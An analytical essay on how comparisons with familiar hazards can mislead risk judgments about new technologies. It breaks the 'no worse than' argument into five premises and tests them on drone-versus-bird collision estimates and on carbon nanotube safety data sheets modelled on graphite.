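# When comparisons to familiar hazards mislead risk judgments about new technologies

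## The "no worse than" argument and its five premises

People often judge the danger of a new technology by comparing it with a familiar danger. In *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace?*, Dourado and Hammond (2016) used 25 years of US records of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife to judge the danger of small drones. They treated extra drones much like extra birds and concluded that drones of up to about 2 kilograms, flying alone, pose minimal risk to aircraft.

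The same reasoning, here called the "no worse than" argument, appears in many other debates. People put up with the harm a familiar hazard does, and a new technology does no more harm, so people should put up with the technology too. Advocates have used it to defend nuclear reactors, on the grounds that a reactor disaster is less likely than a deadly meteorite, and chatbots, on the grounds that they give a would-be attacker nothing that a search engine would not. The phrase "no more harm" combines several claims about how often things go wrong, how badly, and under what protection, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true.

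### Terms

The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". A wet floor is a hazard whether or not anybody slips on it. Severity is the harm done by one event or one dose. A fall that breaks a hip is more severe than one that bruises it. Exposure is the amount of activity over which events are counted, such as hours flown or miles driven. Two crashes in a million miles is a crash rate a hundred times higher than two crashes in a hundred million miles.

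Risk combines how often harmful events happen with how severe they are, most simply by multiplying the two. A machine that breaks down once in 1,000 hours and does £500 of damage each time has an expected cost of 50 pence an hour. In the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) list expected harm among several measures of risk and warn that none of them is risk itself. They add that an expected figure can be informative only about a large population or about the risk to one individual. That warning matters for rare disasters, because the average harm can look small until the year one happens.

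A reference class is the group of past cases from which someone takes a rate and applies it to a new case, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurs within that group. If 30 of the last 100 road tunnels opened late, then past road tunnels are the reference class and 30% is the base rate of lateness. (The next tunnel also belongs to the class of all roadworks and to the class of jobs by its own contractor, and which class to use is an old problem in the philosophy of probability.)

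A safeguard is anything that keeps a hazard's harm down, such as a guard rail, a speed limit, or a driver's habit of braking when a ball rolls into the road. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds to what would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) uses this idea to assess AI models that anyone can download. If such a model repeats biological facts that are already on Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk, so its marginal risk is low. The paper's method treats existing risk and existing defences as separate steps, which is useful because someone comparing hazards can judge the existing risk correctly and still overlook the defences.

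### What the argument has to assume

Five premises carry the argument from "people live with this" to "people should accept that":

1. The severity premise: one event or dose of the new thing does no more harm than one event or dose of the familiar hazard.
2. The frequency premise: harmful events are no more common with the new thing, over comparable exposure.
3. The safeguards premise: whatever limits the harm from the familiar hazard also limits the harm from the new thing.
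4. The worst-case premise: the available record covers the worst the new thing can do, both now and as it changes.
5. The acceptance premise: people are right to tolerate the familiar harm, and would be right to tolerate the new harm on top of it.

A hazard's death rate is the frequency of its events multiplied by the average deaths per event, so errors in the two estimates multiply too. Suppose a familiar hazard causes one event every 100,000 hours and one death per hundred events. If a new machine's events are ten times as common and ten times as deadly, calling it "no worse" understates its death rate by a factor of 100.

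| | Events per hour | Deaths per event | Deaths in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the comparison assumes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Events ten times as common | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Events also ten times as deadly | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

Neither mistake would look outrageous alone, since estimates for a new technology can easily be off by a factor of ten. Together they make the answer wrong by a factor of a hundred. If they were in opposite directions, they would cancel, and the comparison could give the right number by luck.

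The safeguards premise is easy to miss because the measured rate of a familiar hazard already includes the effect of its safeguards. The record of bird strikes, for instance, reflects years of work by airports to remove the wetlands and waste dumps that attract large birds. Draining a marsh to keep geese away from a runway does nothing about drones. Anyone who applies a familiar hazard's rate to a new hazard therefore has to show that the safeguards also work against the new one.

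This premise is explicit in some comparisons. Ames, Profet and Gold (1990), in *Nature's chemicals and synthetic chemicals*, compare synthetic chemicals with the natural toxins in plant food. They argue that animals have a broad array of general defences against plant poisons, and that these defences also work against synthetic toxins. Because they state the premise, a critic can see that the comparison fails for any synthetic chemical that gets past the defences.

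The worst-case premise is usually weak because the new technology has a short record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical researchers, gives the rule of thumb that if no harmful event occurs among *n* patients (with *n* above 30), the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If we treat each hour of a machine's use like one patient, 10,000 hours without a death are compatible with a rate as high as 3 deaths in 10,000 hours. If the familiar hazard kills once in a million hours, the new machine could be 300 times as deadly. Ruling out a rate higher than the familiar one would take about three million hours without a death.

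A long record can also mislead if most of the harm comes from a few very large events. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed about 76,000 people and the average epidemic about 4.9 million, because a handful of plagues account for most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that deaths from contagious disease cannot sensibly be compared with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, where no single event can dominate the total. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, answers commentators who called it foolish to worry about Ebola, which killed two Americans in 2016, when diabetes kills so many more. He points out that if a newspaper reported that two billion people had died suddenly, Ebola would be a far more likely cause than diabetes.

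The statistics behind this are in dispute. Cirillo and Taleb hold that epidemic deaths are "fat-tailed", meaning that the chance of a larger event falls so slowly with size that past averages are a very poor guide to future deaths. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) argues that the historical data do not establish this, because simulated data from a log-normal curve, which is not fat-tailed in that sense, show the same patterns. The paper also points out that log-normal risks can be enormous, and on either curve a run of quiet years is weak evidence about the worst case.

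The record also has to apply to the technology in its future form. Dourado and Hammond based their estimate on drones that fly alone, and wrote that one would want to revisit it if swarms became common.

The acceptance premise differs from the others because counting events cannot establish it. People may tolerate a familiar harm because it brings benefits, because they chose it, because nobody can do anything about it, or because nobody has dealt with it yet. Only some of these reasons apply to a new harm. A new harm also usually adds to the old one. If birds cause ten damaging collisions a year and drones come to cause another ten, drones are no worse than birds, but the total number of damaging collisions has doubled.

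The argument can still be sound, and regulators have written versions of it into their rules, with several of the premises as conditions. A European Union railway safety regulation (2013) lets a company that changes part of a railway treat a risk as acceptable if a "reference system" already covers it. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces and run under similar operating and environmental conditions. Where the new system differs, the company has to show that it is at least as safe, or add safety measures. The regulation also includes most or all of the acceptance premise, because the reference system must have proved safe enough in use that it would still qualify for approval. An old design that remains in use only because nobody has replaced it does not count.

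The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a similar provision. A developer who signs it may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model scores essentially no higher on capability tests, and no known difference in behaviour or safety measures would materially raise the risk. The developer must leave a wide margin for uncertainty. The code is less strict than the railway rule about the reference. A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Both rules compare systems of the same kind, whereas public arguments about new technology often compare a machine with an animal, or a power station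 with a meteorite, without checking the conditions.

### Why people borrow a record

People have to make decisions about a new technology before it has a long record. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, observe that people often evaluate the risks of unfamiliar technologies by comparing them with more familiar ones. The alternative is often intuition or the developers' plans and hopes, both of which have a poor reputation as guides.

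The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that planners are too optimistic because they take an "inside view", focusing on the details of their own project and neglecting how similar projects turned out. The "outside view" starts from those earlier outcomes. Planners have since turned it into a method called reference class forecasting. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explicitly states the method's assumption that a new project will do no better and no worse than comparable past ones. This assumption closely resembles the "no worse than" argument. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2013) argues that when people apply both views with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate, though it may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes.

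Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, concede that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, but argue that such projects stand to gain most from having one. That seems right, but their cases are transport projects, where planners can establish that the past projects are comparable. The success of reference classes there lends rather little support to applying a rate observed in birds to machines. A borrowed record is probably better than a hunch, but worse than even a modest test of the technology itself.

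Comparisons also make numbers easier to understand. Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988), in *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, part of a manual for managers of chemical plants, point out that most people know how long three feet is but have no similar sense of a lifetime risk of 0.047. They recommend using comparisons to convey the size of a risk, but reject as a "false argument" the claim that a risk is acceptable because it is smaller than the risk of driving.

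Listeners take that further step readily, at least when nobody objects. In *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) asked 117 people to act as jurors in an invented case against a company whose asbestos was in a school. All were told that three years at the school carried a lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million. Of those who heard only this, 54% found the company guilty. A second group also saw a table, explained by an expert, in which the asbestos ranked far below peanut butter (11 deaths per million) and diet soft drinks (170), and 30% of them voted guilty. A third group saw the same table and then read another expert's criticism that the average hid higher peaks during repairs, that the children had not chosen the risk, and that a risk lower than an accepted one need not be acceptable. In that group, 52% voted guilty. Slovic and colleagues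 acknowledge that the trial was artificial and the arguments were abbreviated, and the groups held only 27 to 60 people each.

Asking people which comparisons they dislike won't identify the bad ones either. The chemical industry manual ranked comparisons from most to least acceptable, with comparisons of the same risk at two different times near the top and comparisons of unrelated risks at the bottom. Roth and colleagues had four groups judge 14 examples from the manual and found no correlation between the groups' judgments and the ranking. In any case, a listener can find a comparison agreeable even when its premises are false.

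### False conclusions and bad comparisons

A "no worse than" argument can fail in two ways, which critics often confuse. Its conclusion may be false because the new technology does more harm than the familiar hazard, or does harm that people should not accept. Or the comparison may be bad because a premise is false or unsupported, even though the conclusion is true.

Slovic and colleagues report that technical studies had generally found the risk to schoolchildren from asbestos to be very small, so a juror who concluded that the risk was low was probably right. But the comparison with peanut butter didn't establish this, since the figure of 0.23 came from a separate estimate. The comparison also didn't show that children should bear the risk.

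The distinction also applies to claims that a technology is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse downloadable AI models and found that six left out parts of a full analysis of marginal risk. The studies therefore could not show an added risk on their own, but Kapoor and colleagues did not infer that the models were safe or that the studies were mistaken. Likewise, refuting a reassuring comparison does not show that a technology is dangerous. Someone who says that a new technology is *as bad as* some past catastrophe needs evidence about severity, frequency and safeguards, just as someone who says it is no worse than a bird does.

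The two failures therefore call for different evidence. Years of accident data can show whether the conclusion was true, but judging the comparison requires testing its premises, for example by firing a drone and a bird of the same weight at the same windscreen. A good safety record does not validate a comparison whose errors happened to cancel, and those errors matter when somebody reuses it. If the original estimate put severity ten times too low and frequency ten times too high, it gave the right total for the first model. If the next model flies more often, an analyst who counts its collisions correctly but keeps the old severity figure will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

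## Drones and birds: damage per collision and number of collisions

Dourado and Hammond published their estimate in March 2016, three months after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that owners would have to register any drone heavier than 250 grams. They doubted that small drones endangered anybody. No consumer drone had yet hit an aircraft in US airspace, so they based their estimate on bird collisions. Since then, engineers have fired drones at aircraft wings and into a running jet engine, and a few drones have hit aircraft in flight. With this evidence, we can check separately how much damage a drone does and how often one hits an aircraft.

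### The 2016 estimate

The calculation multiplies two numbers: collisions per hour of flight, and the share of collisions that do damage.

For the first number, Dourado and Hammond started from the 13,414 collisions with birds and flying mammals that airlines, airports and pilots reported in 2014, with a flock counting as one collision. They put the number of birds in US airspace at 10 billion, which means that a little over one bird in a million hits an aircraft each year. A study of birds near wind turbines had found that they spend about as much time flying as perching, so each bird got half a year in the air, or 4,380 hours:

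13,414 ÷ (10 billion × 4,380 hours) = 3.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ strikes per hour

That is 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ strikes per 100,000 hours of bird flight.

For the second number, they took strikes by single animals from 2009 onwards, when reporting became more complete, and estimated how the chance of damage rises with the animal's weight. Animals weighing about 2 kilograms damaged the aircraft in roughly 20% of strikes and injured or killed someone in roughly 0.2%. Multiplying the collision rate by 20% gives 6.12 × 10⁻⁶ damaging collisions per 100,000 hours. At these rates, a 2-kilogram drone would damage one aircraft every 1.87 million years of continuous flight, and injure or kill someone aboard every 187 million years.

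They thought even this was too pessimistic, because drone operators understand flight paths better than birds do, batteries run down quickly, and many drones sit idle for months. (The last two points reduce the hours a drone flies. They don't reduce its collisions per hour.)

Dourado and Hammond acknowledged that a drone might do more damage than a bird of the same weight because its materials are harder. They wrote that nobody could yet measure the difference, because the FAA required engine makers to test against birds but not drones. They also left out flocks of birds, swarms of drones and deliberate attacks.

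The study compared rates based on different kinds of flight hours and did not mention the mismatch. Its strike rate was per hour of bird flight, while its benchmark of 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per 100,000 flight hours was based on aircraft flight. An FAA task force had cited that benchmark as acceptable for general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying apart from the airlines. The risk to someone in an aeroplane depends on collisions per hour of their own flight, and therefore on how many drones are in the air. If drones fly a hundred hours for every hour that aircraft fly, the rate per aircraft hour is a hundred times the rate per drone hour. The study's injury estimate would still fall below the benchmark after that correction, so this mistake alone does not overturn the conclusion.

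### Why a drone hits harder than a bird

A bird is more than 70% water. When an aircraft hits one at several hundred kilometres an hour, the forces far exceed what flesh and bone can resist, and the bird spreads across the surface almost like a liquid. In *Drone vs. Jet Engine*, Sukel quotes engineers who describe birds "liquefying" as they pass through an engine, while a drone's metal parts remain solid.

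Those parts make up about half the weight of the DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone of 1.2 kilograms. *Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* (2025), by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, lists the battery at 342 grams, each of the four motors at 51 grams and the camera at 52 grams.

A bird and a drone of equal weight and speed carry the same momentum and energy. The bird's body flows outwards on impact, which spreads the force over a wide area. The drone's motor keeps its shape and pushes on a patch a few centimetres across, so it can tear a thin aluminium skin that would dent under the bird. EASA's *Vulnerability of manned aircraft to drone strikes*, a presentation by the European Union's aviation regulator, compares the forces on a flat plate when it is hit by a bird and by a drone, each weighing about 0.9 kilograms. The drone's forces peaked higher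 and were concentrated where its components hit.

This affects the safeguards premise as well as the severity premise. Manufacturers design the tails of commercial aircraft to withstand an 8-pound (3.6-kilogram) bird and the windshields to withstand a 4-pound one. Few bird strikes end badly, partly because engineers have spent decades building aircraft to survive them, and all that work assumed a soft projectile.

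### The collision tests

ASSURE's *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* (2017) was the first large comparison. It used computer models, checked against physical tests of materials and components, because full-scale crashes would have cost too much and taken too long. According to Werfelman's *Weighing the Damages* (2017), the researchers simulated more than 180 collisions in which a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter or a 1.8-kilogram fixed-wing drone hit a business jet or an airliner similar to a Boeing 737. They also simulated collisions with birds of the same two weights. The baseline speed was 250 knots (about 460 kilometres an hour), to represent a head-on collision with an aircraft that is taking off, landing or circling before it lands.

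The drones did more damage than the birds. On the airliner, either drone could do medium-high damage to the tail surfaces, medium damage to the front edge of the wing and medium-low damage to the windshield. The levels were the same for the business jet, except that the fixed-wing drone could do high damage to its windshield. In the worst cases, the drone broke the main structure and ended up inside the airframe. According to Werfelman, the researchers concluded that the rules for bird strikes are "not appropriate for unmanned aircraft". The study did not examine whether a damaged aircraft could still fly.

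*Risk in the Sky?*, by Gregg, describes a physical test in 2018. The University of Dayton Research Institute fired a DJI Phantom 2 drone, weighing just under a kilogram, at 238 miles an hour into the wing of a Mooney M20, a four-seat aeroplane. The team then fired a gel "bird" of similar weight at another part of the wing. The bird did more visible damage to the front edge, but the drone went in deeper and damaged the main spar, the beam that carries most of the wing's load.

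The drone's manufacturer, DJI (2018), demanded that the institute withdraw the research and its video. It pointed out that the Mooney's top speed is 200 miles an hour and the drone's is 33.5, so the two could not collide at the test speed of 238. Near the ground, where drones fly, the Mooney would be taking off or landing at 81 to 101 miles an hour. DJI put the energy of such a collision at less than a quarter of the energy in the test. Because energy rises with the square of speed, DJI's own figures give between 23% and 32% if the drone is flying at full speed towards the aeroplane. The objection is still sound, because a drone could not hit a Mooney at the speed tested.

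In a statement carried by Aerospace Testing International, the institute replied that the wing represented the front edge of an airliner's wing and that the speed matched an airliner's fast approach. It added that the FAA had set no parameters for drone collision tests, and it amended its news release. That explains the speed, but a light aeroplane's wing is a doubtful substitute for part of an airliner. Neither complaint affects the comparison much, because the bird and the drone hit the same kind of wing at the same speed. A bigger weakness is that the institute compared only one shot of each, and the two hit different places on the wing.

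The widest set of results comes from the defence company QinetiQ's work for the European regulator. QinetiQ's *Guidance on the design of drones* (2023) draws on about 1,500 simulated collisions of five drones with seven categories of aeroplane and helicopter. The drones ranged from a 249-gram pocket model to a 3.4-kilogram professional one. QinetiQ checked its simulations by firing drones and drone parts at real aircraft structures, including spinning tail rotors. It classed damage as hazardous if it threatened the safety of the flight, even if a crash was not certain.

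QinetiQ compared bird and drone impacts on two structures, the front edge of a business jet's horizontal tail and the windshield of a large helicopter. In some cases the drone did hazardous damage at about 55% of the speed that a bird of equal weight needed, and so with about 30% of the bird's kinetic energy. Differences between multi-rotor drone designs were small compared with the difference between drones and birds.

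The danger also varied greatly between aircraft. At take-off speed, the 249-gram drone could do hazardous damage to some parts of the light single-propeller aeroplane, and a 540-gram drone could do the same to the airliner's horizontal tail. Every drone in the study could do hazardous damage to the small helicopter's tail rotor, even with the helicopter hovering, but a polycarbonate windshield on a slightly larger helicopter deflected even the 3.4-kilogram drone. EASA notes that the simulations assumed head-on collisions and aluminium airframes, whereas many newer aircraft use composites.

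These results count against Dourado and Hammond's argument on the weight limit. They argued that drones of up to 2 kilograms posed minimal risk, and that even countries with higher registration thresholds were acting responsibly. QinetiQ found potentially hazardous damage to an airliner from a drone about a quarter of that weight. EASA took the results as support for lighter rules only below 250 grams, the threshold the FAA had already set.

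The evidence on engines is more reassuring. In September 2025, ASSURE reported on a test at a US Navy site in California, where a gas gun fired a 1.2-kilogram Phantom 3 drone at 94 metres a second into a CFM56-7B, a common airliner engine. The engine was running at take-off speed, with the fan turning at about 5,180 revolutions a minute. The drone disintegrated in a fireball, several fan blades lost pieces of their front edges, and the upper part of one blade broke off.

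The researchers rated the damage to the fan as level 3 on a scale of 4, which means that the engine might have to shut down. That is still within what the engine's certification covers, since manufacturers have to show that an engine can lose a whole blade, contain the debris and shut down safely. The team deliberately tested at take-off speed and aimed near the outer ends of the blades, because earlier simulations had shown that these conditions damage the fan most. Aiming there also made debris less likely to enter the engine's core, so the test was not the worst case for the parts behind the fan. The team tested one drone hitting one point on one engine and fired no bird for comparison, so the test cannot show how much worse a drone is than a bird. It does suggest that if one small drone enters one engine, an airliner should still be able to land on the other. QinetiQ came to a similar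 view from earlier studies and rated the hazard from engine ingestion as low.

The severity premise is therefore false, at least for drones and birds of equal weight hitting wings, tails and windshields. How much this changes the 2016 estimate depends on whether one counts damage or injuries. Dourado and Hammond assumed that 20% of collisions cause damage. If every drone collision did, their estimated rate would rise only fivefold, to one damaging collision in about 370,000 years of flight. They put the chance of injury at 0.2%, which could be too low by a much larger factor, and none of the tests measures the true chance.

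### How many collisions have happened

Three collisions since the estimate came out are well documented, did damage and happened in the United States:

- In 2017 a hobby drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter after its operator had flown it out of sight. The helicopter returned safely with minor damage to a rotor.
- On 4 December 2019 a news helicopter hit something over central Los Angeles. Aerossurance's *Drone / Helicopter Mid Air Collision over LA City Hall 'Probable' Say NTSB* (2020) gives the finding of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents: the object was hard, made of polycarbonate, and matched a small drone in size and features.
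- On 9 January 2025 a small consumer drone hit a Super Scooper, an aeroplane that was dropping water on the Palisades Fire near Los Angeles. According to Avitt (2026), in *Busy airspace*, it left a hole of 3 by 6 inches in the left wing, and the aeroplane landed safely.

The official count is similar. Carey's *NTSB Counts Three Confirmed And Three Suspected Drone Collisions* reports three confirmed US collisions since 2017 and three suspected ones.

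Pilots' reports are poor evidence of how many collisions occur, though counting them would give a far higher number. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot approaching New York's Kennedy airport told controllers that a drone had hit the aircraft just above the cockpit at about 3,000 feet. ABC News' *JetBlue flight reports striking drone while landing at JFK* (2026) says that the airline and the FAA inspected the aircraft and found no damage or sign of a collision, so the report remains unconfirmed. Dourado and Hammond cite an earlier review by the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, which examined 764 incidents that the FAA had presented as near misses and judged only 27 genuine. The association had an interest in that result, but the FAA's own notes on several cases recorded that the pilot had said it was not a near miss. Pilots also fail to see some drones. Avitt quotes a pilot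 who compares them to birds that flash in front of a car.

Whether three damaging collisions fit the estimate depends on how many hours drones have flown, which nobody records. At one damaging collision per 16.3 billion hours, three would be expected in about 49 billion hours. A fleet of 1.78 million drones, somewhat more than the million or so that Dourado and Hammond thought were in the country in 2016, would reach that total in ten years if every drone flew seven and a half hours a day. A fourth damaging collision would raise the requirement to ten hours a day. Hobby drones fly far less than that, as Dourado and Hammond themselves insisted when they wrote about short battery lives.

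The table shows what their rate predicts for the same fleet on different assumptions about use.

| Hours flown per drone per year | Damaging collisions expected in ten years | Three collisions, as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | about 140 |
| 100 | 0.11 | about 28 |
| 365 (an hour every day) | 0.40 | about 7.5 |
| 2,750 (seven and a half hours every day) | 3.0 | 1 |

Commercial drones complicate this, since a surveying or inspection drone may work most days. Another million of them, each flying two hours a day for the whole decade, would add about 0.45 expected collisions, and that is a generous assumption about their use. With hobby drones flying 20 hours a year included, the total is a little under 0.5, so three collisions would still be about six times the prediction.

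Chance could explain part of the gap, because three is a small number. If the true average were as low as 0.6 per decade, three or more would still occur in about one decade in forty. The estimate predicts close to 0.6 if the commercial fleet is busy, so on that assumption it is just about consistent with the three that occurred. If people fly 20 hours a year and there are few commercial flights, 0.6 is nearly 30 times the prediction. On most plausible assumptions, the estimate is too low by a factor of roughly ten to a few hundred, though the upper end depends on a guess about how much people fly.

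Greater damage per collision is unlikely to account for this on its own. Even if every collision did damage, the fleet of 1.78 million drones would have to fly for an hour and a half every day to cause three damaging collisions at the average bird's hourly collision rate. Drones probably hit aircraft more often per hour than the average bird does.

The circumstances of the collisions suggest a reason. Dourado and Hammond expected human judgment to keep drones away from aircraft, and mostly it does. But the three aircraft involved were two working helicopters and a firefighting aeroplane, and people filming wildfires fly drones in the same low airspace that water-dropping aircraft need. Avitt reports 218 sightings of drones over active US wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. Of the 2025 sightings, 184 were at the Eaton and Palisades fires. Investigators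 sorted the operators into "criminal, careless or clueless", categories that don't apply to birds.

Drones can also cause harm at a fire without hitting an aircraft. When somebody sees an unauthorised drone, the fire manager has to clear the airspace, and flights can stop for up to 15 minutes while the fire keeps burning. Bird-strike records contain no equivalent, so a comparison based on strikes leaves out this harm.

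### Two groups of birds in one sum

Part of the error was in Dourado and Hammond's original calculation, which multiplied the frequency of strikes from all 10 billion birds, most of which are small, by the chance of damage from animals of about 2 kilograms, which are a tiny minority. Either reference class could be defended, but a result that mixes the two describes neither.

The 20% estimate is at least three times too high for the average bird, because most birds are too light to damage an aircraft. If 20% of the 13,414 bird strikes in 2014 had done damage, there would have been about 2,700 damaging strikes that year, but the highest total in any year from 1990 to 2014 was 764. Dourado and Hammond themselves put the share of reported strikes that do damage at about 3% for small birds and 39% for large birds.

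For large birds, by contrast, the estimate is too low. Medium and large animals caused 80% of the 14,314 damaging strikes in the 25 years of data, or roughly 460 a year. At the 2016 rate, it would take about 1.7 billion such animals in the United States to cause that many. Dourado and Hammond say that the large birds behind the worst accidents "do not number in the billions". If, for illustration, there were 100 million medium and large birds, each would cause damaging strikes at 17 times the estimated rate.

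Turkey vultures make a better test because they weigh about as much as the drones in question, and Dourado and Hammond give their number, nearly 1.9 million. At the all-bird rate, aircraft across the whole country would hit about two and a half vultures a year. The FAA's database records the species in a strike where somebody has identified it, but the 2016 paper does not break its total down that way. The recalculation is simple for any yearly count, though. If each vulture flies for half the year and 20% of strikes do damage, the results are:

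| Vultures hit per year | Strikes per 100,000 hours of vulture flight | Years of flight per damaging strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (the all-bird rate) | 0.00003 | 1.87 million |
| 25 | 0.0003 | 190,000 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 47,500 |
| 250 | 0.003 | 19,000 |

Every tenfold increase in vulture strikes cuts the safe interval to a tenth. Using one kind of bird for both numbers could therefore make the 1.87-million-year interval ten or a hundred times shorter, even with no new information about drones.

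Vultures still aren't the right model for drones, because they soar for hours at heights where aircraft fly, whereas most drones stay low and land within the hour. Sparrows that keep to hedges are no better a model. In 2016 the reasonable approach would have been to calculate the rate for several kinds of large bird, report the range, and then argue about whether drones fly more or less dangerously than those birds. Now that drones have a collision record of their own, even three collisions in a guessed number of flight hours are better evidence about drones than 13,414 bird strikes.

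### Deaths aboard aircraft

None of these collisions brought down an airliner. Carey reports that drone collisions in the United States have caused no deaths or major accidents, and the Super Scooper landed safely. Werfelman mentions two collisions with commercial aeroplanes shortly before December 2017 that did only minor damage.

Werfelman's summary of the Aviation Safety Network's drone database includes the one fatal case in the wider record, a 1997 collision that destroyed a Grob G109B motor glider and killed both people in it. The glider was not hit by a consumer drone, since those only came onto the market in 2013, but the collision shows that an unmanned aircraft can kill people in a light aeroplane.

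Collisions with birds have killed more people than collisions with drones. Dourado and Hammond found 12 fatal wildlife strikes in just over 25 years of US records. Only one involved an airline. In 2000, an aircraft hit two deer on landing, and a passenger later died of an infection. In April 2025, a sightseeing helicopter crashed into the Hudson River, killing a family of five and the pilot. CBS News' *Deadly New York helicopter crash in Hudson River last year* (2026) gives a bird strike as the most likely cause, and Skores (2026), in *Tourist helicopter hit flock of birds before crashing into the Hudson River*, identifies the birds as geese.

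A flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009 and forced it down in the Hudson River. A single drone cannot do that, so it was fair to leave flocks out of the comparison with drones that fly alone. On this point, comparing a drone with "birds" in general would exaggerate the danger from the drone.

The absence of deaths gives limited support to the 2016 figure. By the rule of three, which estimates an upper limit for the rate of an event that hasn't happened yet, ten years without a fatal collision is compatible with a true average of up to about three per decade. If each of the 1.78 million drones flew 20 hours a year, Dourado and Hammond's rate implies 0.0002 collisions per decade that injure or kill someone. The real risk of death could be thousands of times higher than that and still have produced no deaths in ten years.

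The record better supports the more modest claim that small drones, in the numbers and places people have flown them so far, have probably been less deadly to people in US aircraft than wildlife has. Twelve fatal wildlife strikes in 25 years is nearly five per decade, while a decade without drone deaths is consistent with a rate of up to about three. This comparison is of totals, not damage per collision, and the total for drones will grow with the hours flown. Drones may also get heavier. Gregg quotes the leader of the Dayton tests, who expected that a delivery drone with its package could easily outweigh a Canada goose.

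## Carbon nanotubes and hip implants: approval by resemblance

Dourado and Hammond acknowledged that a drone might do more damage than a bird of the same weight. In the 2000s, companies selling carbon nanotubes often compared them to graphite without a similar caveat, because they had to fill in a safety form and graphite was the nearest familiar material.

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms, one atom thick, rolled into a tube. Some nanotubes have a single wall, and "multi-walled" ones consist of several nested tubes. Most are a few nanometres wide, so tens of thousands would fit across a human hair, but they can be several millimetres long. They are among the strongest and stiffest materials known. Graphite, the material in pencils, consists of the same sheets stacked flat. *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* (Yong, 2008) reports that some people therefore assumed nanotubes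 would be no more dangerous than graphite.

### The limit for graphite

Suppliers of hazardous substances give workplaces a safety data sheet, which lists the hazards, the precautions and any limit on how much workers may breathe in. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets legal limits, had none for nanotubes. However, its reference page for workplace inspectors and chemists, *Graphite, Synthetic (Total Dust)* (2005), described nanotubes as a new form of synthetic graphite, for which the limit was 15 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air. Notes on the same page mentioned mouse studies suggesting that the general dust limit would not protect workers from serious lung damage. A supplier could follow the official classification by copying the limit onto a data sheet without mentioning these studies.

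Many safety data sheets for carbon nanotubes treated them like graphite. Technology Law Source (2007) describes a sheet from Helix, a Texas manufacturer, that used graphite's chemical registry number and indicated no known toxic hazards. *An Evaluation of MSDS and Labels* (Frangos, 2010), a review for Australia's workplace safety agency, examined 12 data sheets for nanotubes. Eleven treated the hazard as equivalent to graphite's, and ten gave graphite's exposure limit.

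Those eleven sheets warned that nanotubes irritate the skin, eyes or airways, although skin-patch tests and tests on rabbits' eyes had found no notable irritation. They left out the inflammation and scarring that researchers had found in rodents' lungs. The twelfth, from Australia, warned of possible irreversible effects from inhaling nanotubes and advised users to treat all of them as a significant hazard unless clear evidence showed otherwise. Its writers had no more data than the others, but they didn't use graphite as a stand-in where data on nanotubes were missing.

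### What a long fibre does in the chest

Asbestos is dangerous mainly because of the shape of its fibres. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* (Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) explains that the most harmful fibres are long, thin and durable, and that chemistry matters chiefly because it affects durability. In one experiment it reviews, rats breathed equal masses of the same kind of asbestos, either as long fibres or milled into short ones. The long fibres caused substantial scarring and tumours, and the short ones caused almost none.

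A thin fibre can get deep into the lung because it lines up with the airflow and travels like a particle about three times its width, almost regardless of its length. The deep lung relies on macrophages, immune cells that engulf particles and carry them away. A macrophage can engulf a speck of dust or a short fibre, but it can't stretch around a long one. While it tries, it releases substances that inflame the surrounding tissue, a process called "frustrated phagocytosis". Macrophages can clear the pieces if the fibre dissolves or breaks up, but the inflammation continues if the fibre is durable.

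Donaldson and colleagues propose that much the same happens in the pleura, the double membrane around the lungs. Some inhaled particles reach the space between its two layers, and fluid normally carries them out through small pores. Long fibres get stuck at the pores, where macrophages again fail to engulf them. Years of inflammation there could explain mesothelioma, a cancer of the pleura that is nearly always caused by asbestos.

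Macrophages are therefore a safeguard, and anyone who applies graphite's limit to nanotubes assumes that macrophages will clear a long, stiff tube as well as they clear ordinary carbon dust. Ames, Profet and Gold at least stated the equivalent premise for synthetic chemicals, but the data sheets omitted the assumption about nanotubes.

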